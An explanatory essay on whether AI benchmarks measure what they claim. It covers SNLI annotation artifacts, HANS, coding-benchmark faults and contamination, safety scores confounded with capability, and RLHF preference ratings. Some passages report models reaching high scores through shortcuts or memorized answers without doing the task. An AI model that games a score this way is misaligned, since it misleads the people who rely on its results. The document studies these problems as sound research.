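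Many researchers treated the task as a test of general language understanding, because working out what follows from a sentence seems to require understanding it. They wanted systems that could understand language, and their proxy was the share of test pairs a system labeled correctly. In 2018, three teams found that simple programs could correctly label about two-thirds of the pairs in one of the most popular tests without reading the premise.

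### How workers wrote the hypotheses

That test was the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI, described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). It has about 570,000 pairs, and the premises are mostly captions of photographs from Flickr. About 2,500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, wrote the hypotheses. Each worker read a caption without seeing the photograph, then wrote one caption that was definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The sentences about dogs come from the workers' instructions. Because workers supplied one hypothesis of each kind, a program that always gives the same answer is right only about a third of the time.

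Williams, Nangia and Bowman used nearly the same procedure to build MultiNLI, which they describe in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017). Its 433,000 pairs, to which 387 workers contributed, cover ten genres, including telephone conversations, government documents and fiction.

Both teams checked their labels by having four more workers label each pair in a large sample. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98 percent of the sampled pairs in each corpus. This is good evidence that people who read both sentences agree on the answer, but it doesn't show whether a system has to read both to find it.

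The workers' habits made it possible to guess the label without reading the caption. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of a contradiction, since denying a caption is an easy way to contradict it. Another easy way is to say that the people in the photograph are sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. Contradictions also often mentioned cats, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. To write an entailment, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "guitar" with "instrument". To write a neutral sentence, they added an adjective or a reason, which made neutral sentences longer.

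*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports how often individual words appeared with each label. In SNLI, "nobody" occurred 52 times, always in contradictions, and 88 percent of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping" were in contradictions. Williams and colleagues had already noticed a milder pattern in MultiNLI, where 48 percent of the development examples with negation were contradictions.

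### Hiding the premise

Gururangan and colleagues, Poliak and colleagues, and Tsuchiya (*Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, 2018) each trained a classifier on the hypotheses and their labels alone to find out how well these clues predicted the labels. They compared the results with the majority-class baseline, the score for always giving the most common label.

| Test | Accuracy with premise hidden | Majority-class baseline | Study |
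|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 69.0% | 34.3% | Poliak and colleagues |
| SNLI | 67.0% | 34.3% | Gururangan and colleagues |
| SNLI | 63.3% | 34.3% | Tsuchiya |
| MultiNLI, genres in the training data | 53.9% | 35.4% | Gururangan and colleagues |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 52.3% | 35.2% | Gururangan and colleagues |
| SICK | 56.9% | 56.9% | Poliak and colleagues |
| SICK | 56.7% | 56.7% | Tsuchiya |

The programs were simple. Tsuchiya's combined the probabilities of individual words, ignoring their order, and still got 63.3 percent on SNLI. The same method gained nothing on SICK, an older test whose sentences also describe everyday scenes. SICK's sentences were derived from existing ones by rule, which Tsuchiya suspects explains the difference.

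Poliak and colleagues tested their program on ten data sets, and it beat the majority-class baseline on six. On one of these, it reached 86.6 percent without the premise, while the best published result with both sentences was 80.6 percent. The hypotheses in that data set included claims that someone or something was sentient, and the program had learned that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different kind of clue because it reflects a fact about the world, not a habit of the workers.

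Gururangan and colleagues also divided the SNLI test set into "easy" pairs, which their classifier labeled correctly without seeing the premise, and "hard" pairs, which it got wrong. They then tested three leading models that read both sentences. The best model scored 93.4 percent on the easy pairs and 72.7 percent on the hard ones. They concluded that researchers had overestimated progress on the task.

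Deleting the easy pairs can create new clues. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, makes the word a clue that a pair is neutral or an entailment. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the clues across the labels instead. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) leaves the data unchanged and modifies the training, using a classifier that reads only the hypothesis.

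### Tests built to defeat the clues

A system that reads both sentences can still take shortcuts. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", and a system could get this right by assuming that a premise entails any sentence made from its words. The same assumption wrongly implies that "The actor was paid by the judge" entails "The actor paid the judge". The training data for MultiNLI contain 2,158 pairs that support the assumption and only 261 that contradict it.

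McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS to check whether models rely on this assumption or two narrower versions of it. They generated 30,000 pairs from templates, and the assumptions give the wrong answer for half of them. They tested four models, including BERT, which was then among the best language models available and scored 84 percent on MultiNLI. On the half where the assumptions fail, the models mostly scored below 10 percent, although guessing would give 50. BERT never recognized that a sentence such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer saw the doctor".

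Sentence difficulty does not explain these results. Crowdworkers averaged 76 percent accuracy on a sample of HANS, and did almost equally well whether or not the right answer was entailment. Three linguists averaged 97 percent.

McCoy and colleagues then retrained the models on MultiNLI plus 30,000 new pairs like those in HANS. BERT now did very well on HANS, but its MultiNLI score rose only from 84.1 to 84.4 percent. Two versions of BERT that handled word order very differently therefore got almost the same score on MultiNLI. The retrained model may have learned the templates more than the general principle, since it sometimes failed completely on kinds of sentences left out of the added training data.

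A test of argument comprehension failed more completely. Each item gives a claim, such as "Google is not a harmful monopoly", and a reason, such as "People can choose not to use Google". The system must choose which of two statements connects them. The right choice here is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the test, reported that simple neural models did no better than guessing when their training data included reversed versions of the arguments, and cited this as evidence that the task couldn't be solved just by looking at the words.

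BERT later scored 77 percent in its best run, only three points below the average for untrained people. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, doubted this result because the task seems to require knowledge that BERT had no obvious way of getting. They found that in 64 percent of the items, only one of the two statements contained "not", and that statement was correct 61 percent of the time. When they trained BERT on the pairs of statements alone, without the claim or reason, its best run still reached 71 percent.

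They then removed the clue by adding a copy of each item with the claim negated and the right answer switched. When the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, for example, the right choice becomes the statement that all other search engines redirect to it. Every word in the two statements now appeared equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT, still trained on the original arguments, averaged 50 percent and never exceeded 53.

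Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned "nothing about argument comprehension". The balanced test supports this for BERT models trained on that data set's 1,210 arguments. The original test may still have been useful for people, who had no such training and presumably answered by thinking about the argument. As Messick's account of validity would suggest, the same score can support different conclusions about a person and a trained model.

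BERT is much weaker than the language models of 2026, so its failures in 2019 don't indicate how current models would do on the same tests. Current models also often attempt such tasks from an instruction or a few examples, which gives them less chance to learn the habits of a particular group of workers. *Lost in Inference* (2024) still used the older SNLI and MultiNLI tests to evaluate large language models.

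### What a premise-blind score implies

If a program can get 67 percent on SNLI without the premise, a score of 67 percent is no evidence of inference. But results on the hard pairs, the ones that the premise-blind classifier got wrong, are some evidence that SNLI scores partly measured inference. The best model scored 72.7 percent on these pairs, while a model that relied only on the same clues as the classifier would score zero.

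One of Tsuchiya's models got 65.6 percent of his own set of hard pairs right when it could read the premises, and 34.7 percent when he replaced every premise word with a blank symbol. SNLI scores therefore seem to have been partly valid, like medical costs as a proxy for health needs. For BERT, the argument test was closer to graphology, because BERT's score fell to chance when the clues were removed.

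In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) examined whether a model trained on flawed data can still learn to use the premise. They chose examples whose labels a simpler model had guessed correctly, often from the hypothesis alone, and rewrote the rest of each example so that a different label became correct and any clue in the hypothesis suggested the wrong one. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" originally contradicted a premise about a girl walking an ox in a green field. They changed the premise so that the girl was riding the ox in the Sahara, which made the same hypothesis an entailment.

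Srikanth and Rudinger tested RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 300 edited SNLI pairs. It averaged 73 percent, while a model that only counted words and short phrases got 16 percent. RoBERTa was clearly using the premises, though it scored only 42 percent when the right answer changed from neutral to entailment. They conclude that a high premise-blind score is a warning that a model might be ignoring the premise, not proof that it does. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) studied more tasks and data sets and found that some models still rely on clues in only part of the input, depending on the task and the data.

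This reply defends the models more than the test. RoBERTa's ordinary SNLI score of 91 percent could not have shown whether the model used the premises, so Srikanth and Rudinger had to write new examples to find out. Using the premise is also necessary for inference but not sufficient. A system that only checks whether the hypothesis repeats words from the premise still uses the premise, and HANS was built to detect such systems.

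For the same reason, a low premise-blind score does not show that a test is sound. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), by Feng and colleagues, shows that a data set can contain trivial patterns visible only in the full input. Suppose half the premises and half the hypotheses contain a meaningless code word, and the label is entailment whenever both or neither contain it. Neither sentence alone gives any information about the label, but a program that checks both for the code word gets every answer right.

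Real data contain weaker patterns of this kind. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8 percent of the entailed hypotheses in SNLI used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2 percent of the other hypotheses. So with equal numbers of each label, a hypothesis that uses only the premise's words is an entailment about 96 percent of the time. Gururangan and colleagues also cite earlier work that found word overlap and negation highly predictive in SICK, the test on which programs that did not see the premise gained nothing.

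The gap between the full score and the premise-blind score can also mislead. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) presents a test with hypotheses that people wrote to fool existing models. In its second round, RoBERTa scored 43.3 percent with the premise and 42.6 percent without it. The paper attributes the small gap to the test's difficulty, since RoBERTa scored about 86 percent on MultiNLI with the same training data. If that is right, the model failed to use premises that contained the answer.

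### Whether this was a Goodhart failure

Someone could object that Goodhart's law explains the whole episode. Mechanical Turk normally pays by the task, so people who write faster earn more per hour. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers adopted their shortcuts to write quickly, and Poliak and colleagues write that the procedure didn't "incentivize" less obvious examples. On this view, the number of completed hypotheses was a proxy for useful test material, and the workers optimized it.

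This may be how the clues got into the data, but it concerns a different proxy. The workers gained nothing from any AI system's accuracy, and the clues were already in SNLI when researchers first used it to compare systems. If an incentive distorts how people produce data, a measure later built on that data can be invalid from its first use, as can happen with arrest records from a police force that rewards arrests.

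Speed also cannot explain all the patterns. The example in the SNLI instructions contains "animals", "outdoors" and the phrase "to catch a stick", which illustrate three of the habits that Gururangan and colleagues found. They think the example probably primed the workers, and it could have primed well-paid, unhurried ones too. None of the three 2018 studies varied the pay or the instructions, so they can't separate the effects of speed and priming.

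Training the models is a better candidate for the optimization that spoiled the measure. A system that has never trained on SNLI won't have learned from it to associate sleep with contradiction, and its score might track its ability to draw inferences fairly well. A system trained on half a million pairs written by the same workers learns the association. If someone had used SNLI only to compare systems that weren't trained on it, and then began to compare systems that were, this would be a Goodhart failure.

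But Bowman and colleagues built SNLI largely for training neural networks, and they published scores for trained systems when they released it. As a way to compare trained systems, the measure therefore had this problem from the start. Testing systems that have not trained on the data may help even if the clues remain, but comparing trained systems fairly requires changing the examples.

### Hidden inputs and current models

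Researchers now use the same method on current models, often hiding the question or an image instead of the premise. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) gave 12 language models only the answer choices of multiple-choice questions. The models write out their reasoning before answering, which made it possible to study how they succeeded. In one case, a model picked the only item that does not belong in a kitchen, and it failed when the right answer was changed to a kitchen item. In others, the models recalled relevant facts or eliminated choices. Such strategies may be legitimate uses of knowledge, like knowing that experts are sentient. However, a model's written reasoning may not fully reflect how it reached its answer.

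World knowledge is a bigger problem when the goal is to measure vision. *MMGist* (2026) reports that models answered 66.7 percent of the questions in AI2D, a test about scientific diagrams, without the diagrams, and 51.2 percent of the questions in MMMU, which combines images with expert knowledge, without the images. According to the paper, this happens because the wording sometimes leaves only one plausible answer, and because some questions can be answered from facts the model has already learned. A model that uses such facts may be reasoning well, but its success is still construct-irrelevant variance in a test of vision. The questions themselves may also have been in the model's training data.

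Chance can make such results look worse than they are. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that for 2,190 of 4,751 questions (46 percent), at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered correctly without the image. The 4,751 questions included 536 yes/no and 2,280 multiple-choice questions. If five models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 97 percent of the yes/no questions and 76 percent of questions with four options. If all the multiple-choice questions had four options, guessing alone would produce correct answers to about 2,260 questions. The models did not guess independently, and the number of options ranged from two to ten, so readers can infer little about clues in the questions from the total of 2,190 alone.

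Some recent tests do much better on this check. On the test in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored between 1 and 9 percent without the image. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), removing the image typically reduced accuracy on yes/no questions to about 50 percent, in several cases because the model answered "no" to everything. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) introduces a test of Polish vision-language models and includes one check that hides the image and another that hides the question. Running both makes it easier to locate a clue, but neither can detect a clue that depends on the question and image together.

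*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) adds a way to test whether a model uses a clue that such a check has revealed. It studies language models that act as judges, which read the record of an AI agent's failed task and try to identify the error that caused the failure. The researchers edit the record to move the clue but not the error. If the judge's answer changes, the clue must have caused the change. Srikanth and Rudinger had done the reverse, keeping the clue fixed and changing the evidence. The paper also measures accuracy after the edit, because a judge can depend on a clue without following it to its new location.

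## Whether current AI benchmarks measure the abilities they name

A test can be free of clues like those in SNLI and still measure only a small part of the ability it is named after. Names matter because AI researchers judge progress by a few popular tests, called benchmarks. A benchmark combines a dataset with a scoring rule, and its name often refers to something much broader than the data. GLUE, for example, stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation.

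### Finite tests of general abilities

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues argue that no dataset can measure a general ability such as understanding language or images, because every dataset is finite and reflects the time, place and interests of the people who made it. They compare such a dataset to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to hold everything in the world.

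One of their two main cases is ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition in the 2010s. Its creators took its categories almost unchanged from WordNet, a database of English words that linguists had built for another purpose. In ImageNet's 2011 version, 45 percent of the images came from the United States and only about 1 percent each from China and India.

The other case is GLUE, whose designers collected 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues, then dropped many for practical reasons such as licensing, awkward formats or scores that were already too high. Every remaining task asked a system to classify a sentence or a pair of sentences, and about half were inference tasks like those in SNLI. None tested pragmatics, the way context changes what a speaker means. Messick's term for this kind of gap is construct underrepresentation, and the gap was already there when researchers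 adopted the benchmark. Competition then made the consequences worse. In January 2021, Microsoft described beating the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, as "an important milestone toward general AI".

Being finite does not by itself make a benchmark invalid. Every school exam is finite, yet a test of 50 words drawn at random from a dictionary gives a fair estimate of how many of its words a pupil can spell. The more convincing part of the critique is that nobody defined the full set of tasks that GLUE or ImageNet was supposed to sample, and it is not clear that anyone could for language understanding. As Raji and colleagues point out, knowledge of a language is fairly self-contained, but understanding what people say also takes knowledge of the world, which is open-ended. They think benchmarks are useful for specific, well-defined tasks, but that adding more tasks will not make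 a claim about general ability true.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how far newer benchmarks for language models have these problems. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", and found 2,189 matches. They used a language model to narrow these to 522. Then 29 experts read those papers and accepted 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

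One expert answered a fixed set of questions about each paper, and a second sorted the answers into simpler categories.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability or behavior it measures | 78.2% |
| Selects at least some items deliberately from a defined set of tasks | 55.2% |
| Selects at least some items at random from such a set | 17.1% |
| Uses only data that were easy to get | 12.3% |
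| Combines easily available data with other kinds of sampling | 27.0% |
| Offers some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

Among the benchmarks that defined what they measure, the experts judged 47.8 percent of the definitions to be contested, so only about 41 percent of all the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. Benchmarks for alignment, which test whether a model behaves as people intend, often had contested targets such as "harmlessness".

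A benchmark built from readily available problems can be misleading even when every question is correct. Some benchmarks reuse problems from AIME, an American mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam's writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it will handle larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

The lack of statistics mainly affects comparisons between models. On a benchmark with 500 questions, a score of 80 percent has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the errors in two models' scores are unrelated, a gap of less than about 5 points could easily be due to chance. Many announcements of a new best model are based on smaller gaps.

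These shares are approximate. A second expert coded 46 of the papers independently, and agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

A missing safeguard doesn't prove that a benchmark is invalid. Bean and colleagues apply their own criteria to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and find that its creators never analyzed the errors models made. They still consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics, and object mainly when people treat the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

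### Separating ability from model size

By Campbell and Fiske's criterion, a mathematics benchmark should correlate more strongly with other mathematics benchmarks than with a history quiz. This is hard to check in language models because larger models tend to do better at almost everything. Kearns's master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), tries to account for this effect of model size. Kearns is also the review's second author.

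Psychologists often analyze test scores with a factor model, which explains many scores by a few hidden abilities:

score = loading × ability + error

The loading is how strongly a given test depends on a given ability, and a test can depend on several. Applied to language models, this method may identify size as an "ability". Kearns therefore adds a second equation, in which n is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training:

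ability = w × log(n) + remainder

The weight w can differ between abilities, and the remainder allows two models of equal size to differ. Kearns also transforms the scores, because accuracy usually rises along an S-shaped curve from the level of guessing, c, toward 1. Apart from constants for each task, the transformation is

transformed score = log((score − c) / (1 − score))

Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 publicly available models on 19 multiple-choice tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. The tasks include detecting sarcasm, naming shapes from drawing code and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between scores on two tasks was 0.64, and it was still 0.48 after Kearns removed what model size alone predicted.

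In an ordinary factor model, one dominant factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance the tasks shared. In Kearns's model, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent. They seemed to correspond to simple parsing and counting, to judgments that require some sense of meaning, and to reasoning over several steps. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an artifact of model size.

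The S-shaped transformation, rather than the adjustment for model size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. In the thesis's own results, a version with the transformation but without model size split the variance into 41, 37 and 14 percent, almost exactly as the full model did. Including size gives better results on statistical indices that penalize complexity, but worse results on measures of absolute fit.

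Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities predict scores on a new task. The procedure left out one task and estimated abilities from the other 18. It then used the weaker 80 percent of models to learn how those abilities relate to scores on the omitted task, and predicted the scores of the strongest 20 percent on that task. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method that extracts abilities without allowing for measurement error. The improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70 percent of it came from a single task.

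Predicting from size alone did much worse, with an average error of 3.56. So the tasks appear to measure something besides size, but the thesis doesn't establish whether they measure several distinct abilities. Parameter count doesn't include the amount of training data, so part of the remaining agreement may reflect the scale of training. Many models on the leaderboard are also closely related. In an earlier study that Kearns describes, Ilić and Gignac removed redundant models, reducing their sample from 3,862 to 591, whereas the thesis kept every model with complete results.

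### Safety scores and general ability

The same problem is more serious for safety benchmarks. A safety score that rose whenever models became more capable would lack discriminant validity, and a developer could report progress on safety without having worked on it.

A 2023 factor analysis by Burnell and colleagues, summarized by Kearns, suggests that BBQ, a set of questions written to reveal social bias, may also measure reasoning. Across 29 language models and 34 tasks, BBQ scores loaded on the same factor as two mathematics benchmarks, and Burnell and colleagues named that factor "Reasoning". This makes sense because a model can answer many BBQ questions by reading the accompanying text carefully. With so few models, the analysis fit the data poorly by the usual standards, so the grouping is only suggestive.

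Another example is TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Kearns cites research in which accuracy on it began to rise only once models were trained with a very large amount of computation. A larger model may do better because it knows more, without being more inclined to tell the truth.

Two examples from early language models aren't enough to show how many safety benchmarks have this defect. A researcher could find out by measuring how much of the variance in safety scores is not explained by general ability scores. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.9, they share 81 percent of their variance. If the safety test has a reliability of 0.9, another 10 percent is noise, which leaves about 9 percent for anything specific to safety. Kearns's method could be adapted for this, but BIG-Bench Hard contains no tasks designed to assess safety.

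A safety benchmark can also correlate highly with capability because it measures safe behavior that requires ability, such as recognizing that a request is dangerous. But readers then can't tell from the score whether a capable model would *choose* to behave safely, which is usually what people want to know.

### Faulty tests and remembered answers

Coding benchmarks let researchers separate defects present at release from later corruption. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads the request and the existing code and writes a change, which an automated grader checks by running tests the model never sees. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others check that nothing else has broken.

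The original SWE-bench had many unfair problems, so in 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of these 500, which OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

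The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. For example, one test imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the request, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the request never mentioned. One request describes a single problem with a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three problems. Another 5.1 percent had other faults.

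OpenAI deliberately examined problems that a strong model found hard, so the 59.4 percent is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It found faults in 82 problems, or 16 percent of the 500, and the 362 it did not examine may contain more. All of these faults were present when the benchmark came out, and they lowered scores without any developer having tried to raise them.

Contamination, a separate problem, occurs when a model's training data includes the test problems or their solutions. OpenAI had GPT-5 spend up to 15 turns trying to get other models to reproduce memorized details. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced details of some problems, in some cases including the exact code of the human solution. OpenAI doesn't report how often this happened, so the test shows that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how much this raised their scores.

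The faulty tests increased the advantage from contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the request did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. A better programmer who hadn't read the release notes would probably have failed. The 31 problems make up 6.2 percent of the benchmark, and the best published score had risen 6 points in the preceding six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. Memory may not explain all 31 solutions, but on this evidence a gain of that size need not reflect better programming.

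Contamination counts as a Goodhart failure only if pressure to raise the score caused it. Developers have general reasons to train on public code, and the fixes in SWE-bench were public before anyone built the benchmark from them, so a model could have seen them without that pressure. Bean and colleagues describe a clearer case, in which researchers keep whatever techniques raise a popular score until their methods are tailored to that benchmark, which can happen even if no model has seen an answer.

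OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, and later withdrew the advice. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final judgment, while five engineers reviewed the same tasks separately. The researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 percent). Nobody gave the unflagged tasks the same scrutiny, so either figure could be too low.

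Some of these faults raise scores instead of lowering them. In 9.4 percent of tasks, the engineers considered the main fault to be weak tests, which let incomplete solutions pass. The best pass rate on the public tasks was 80.3 percent, or about 587 tasks. Only 482 tasks remain without the 249 broken ones, so the model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. With the lower count of 200 broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56 of them. Weak tests, lucky guesses about unstated requirements and contamination could all have contributed.

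OpenAI has an interest in these results, because both benchmarks rank its products against competitors'. OpenAI's view of the older benchmark has some independent support. The *SWE-bench Verified* results page from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### Code that passes but would not be accepted

A code change can pass every test and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how often this happens. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five models, the newest from late 2025, without being told who or what had written them. The automated grader had passed 265 of these changes.

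To find out how consistent such judgments are, METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these changes. METR therefore divides every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose work the maintainers accept 34 percent of the time gets an adjusted score of 50 percent.

Even after this adjustment, scores based on the maintainers' decisions were 24 points lower than the automated grader's, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing changes. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests don't cover. These flaws matter only if the goal is usable code. But other changes broke other code or didn't solve the original problem, so the grader was wrong even about whether the code worked.

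METR does not attribute the gap to a fundamental limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after comments, and better instructions might fix many of the problems. But passing 60 percent of the tests doesn't show that a model can resolve 60 percent of such requests to a maintainer's satisfaction.

One of METR's findings appears to contradict OpenAI's audit. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the grader, covering 27 problems, and found valid work on only one problem. With a sample this small, though, the true rate could be as high as about 19 percent. METR also asked whether particular changes should be accepted, while OpenAI asked whether the tests would fail at least one correct solution. And OpenAI chose problems that were difficult for a strong model, including some from two projects that METR's maintainers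 did not cover. Faulty tests could be common among the hardest problems and still have little effect on overall scores.

### Corrections to FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that experts wrote for the benchmark and checked. Nearly all of them are private, which makes contamination less likely, although OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported that the institute had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the original 350.

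Like the faulty coding tests, these errors were in the benchmark from the start. But they probably distorted comparisons between models less than the 42 percent error rate suggests. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts, the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar.

This is what one would expect if many of the errors were wrong answers in the key. Suppose a share e of the answers is wrong, regardless of difficulty, and models never give the same wrong answer as the key. A model that can solve a share p of the problems then scores

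p × (1 − e)

If a third of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a model that can solve 90 percent of the problems scores 60 percent, and one that can solve 60 percent scores 40. The better model still ranks higher, and across all models the score correlates perfectly with the share of problems they can solve. A benchmark can therefore correlate perfectly with an ability and still be badly wrong about how much of it a model has. The error matters most to someone who wants to know whether a model has passed a fixed threshold, or how close it is to solving everything.

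### Agreement among benchmarks

The best defense of benchmarks is that their scores correlate. Burnell and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks, and Ilić and Gignac found 0.73 across a larger group of models. Kearns also describes work by Ruan and colleagues, who reduced the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks to three numbers per model and kept 96.7 percent of the variation. From those numbers, they could predict how stronger models would do on complex tasks outside the seven benchmarks, using only weaker models' results. These predictions would fail if each benchmark measured mainly its own flaws.

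Kearns argues that imperfect benchmarks can together give a good estimate of an ability because their errors tend to cancel out. Averaging reduces errors specific to one benchmark, such as a wrong answer in its key, but not errors that all the benchmarks share. If 30 percent of the error variance is common to all benchmarks, averaging 20 of them leaves 33.5 percent of a single benchmark's error variance, compared with 5 percent if the errors were independent.

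Benchmarks are likely to share errors, because all 19 tasks in Kearns's data are multiple-choice and models trained on much of the same public text may have seen many of the same test questions. Campbell and Fiske required agreement between methods that are as different as possible, which similar benchmarks can't provide. Agreement among similar benchmarks is good evidence that the scores reflect something stable about the models, and it supports using the scores for rough rankings. But it can't establish that this is mathematical reasoning, for example, rather than general ability or the scale of training.

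Benchmarks have mostly been shown to predict scores on other benchmarks. The maintainers' decisions are evidence from outside the benchmarks, and they suggest that coding scores are informative but exaggerate how much of a model's work is usable. METR also cites its finding from early 2025 that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI tools. At the time, the best models could already solve 40 to 52 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

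## Whether human preference ratings measure helpfulness or correctness

Most of what people ask of a chatbot, such as advice or a summary, has no answer key or automated grader, so developers pay people to choose the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. They use the choices as evidence of what people prefer, what helps them and what is correct, but a choice can be good evidence of one and poor evidence of another.

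### From a choice to a score

A rater typically sees a user's message with two answers side by side, and the instructions may let the rater choose the criteria. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told raters to use whatever criteria they thought important and to imagine how happy each answer would make them as the user. Raters earned 30 pence per pair, and the median rater made more than £13 an hour, so they spent less than a minute and a half on each pair.

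Reward models usually turn choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, named after two statisticians. Each answer gets a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a difference of 1 gives 73 percent, and a difference of 2 gives 88 percent. The training objective in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) is to minimize the sum of −log P over all the choices raters made. If 75 percent of raters choose A over B, the best-fitting score difference is log(0.75 / 0.25), or about 1.1.

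The scores therefore measure how reliably raters pick one answer over another, which may have little to do with how much better that answer is. If 90 percent of raters reject an answer because of a typo, it scores 2.2 points lower than its rival. If nobody notices a dangerous mistake in an answer and raters split evenly, it gets the same score as its correct rival.

Oprea and Bâra also point out that raters weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity, while the reward model receives only the final choice. They trained ten language models to predict the choices in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. None reached 0.74 at telling chosen answers from rejected ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding four simple features (length, toxicity, similarity to the prompt, and whether the answer was a refusal) raised the best result to 0.84.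 So raters' choices depended partly on things a program can detect without understanding the answer, although an insult or a needless refusal can be a good reason to reject one.

### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues collected 900 texts, most written by four language models, to find out what overall ratings measure. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten kinds of error, and a separate group scored its overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of what the user had written lowered it much less.

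As an attention check, the researchers sometimes included an answer to a different request. Raters scored it lower more than 97 percent of the time, so nearly all of them were reading. But they also rated these answers as less factual, although they were instructed to judge the facts regardless of the request. This looks like a halo effect, in which a poor overall impression lowers the accuracy rating.

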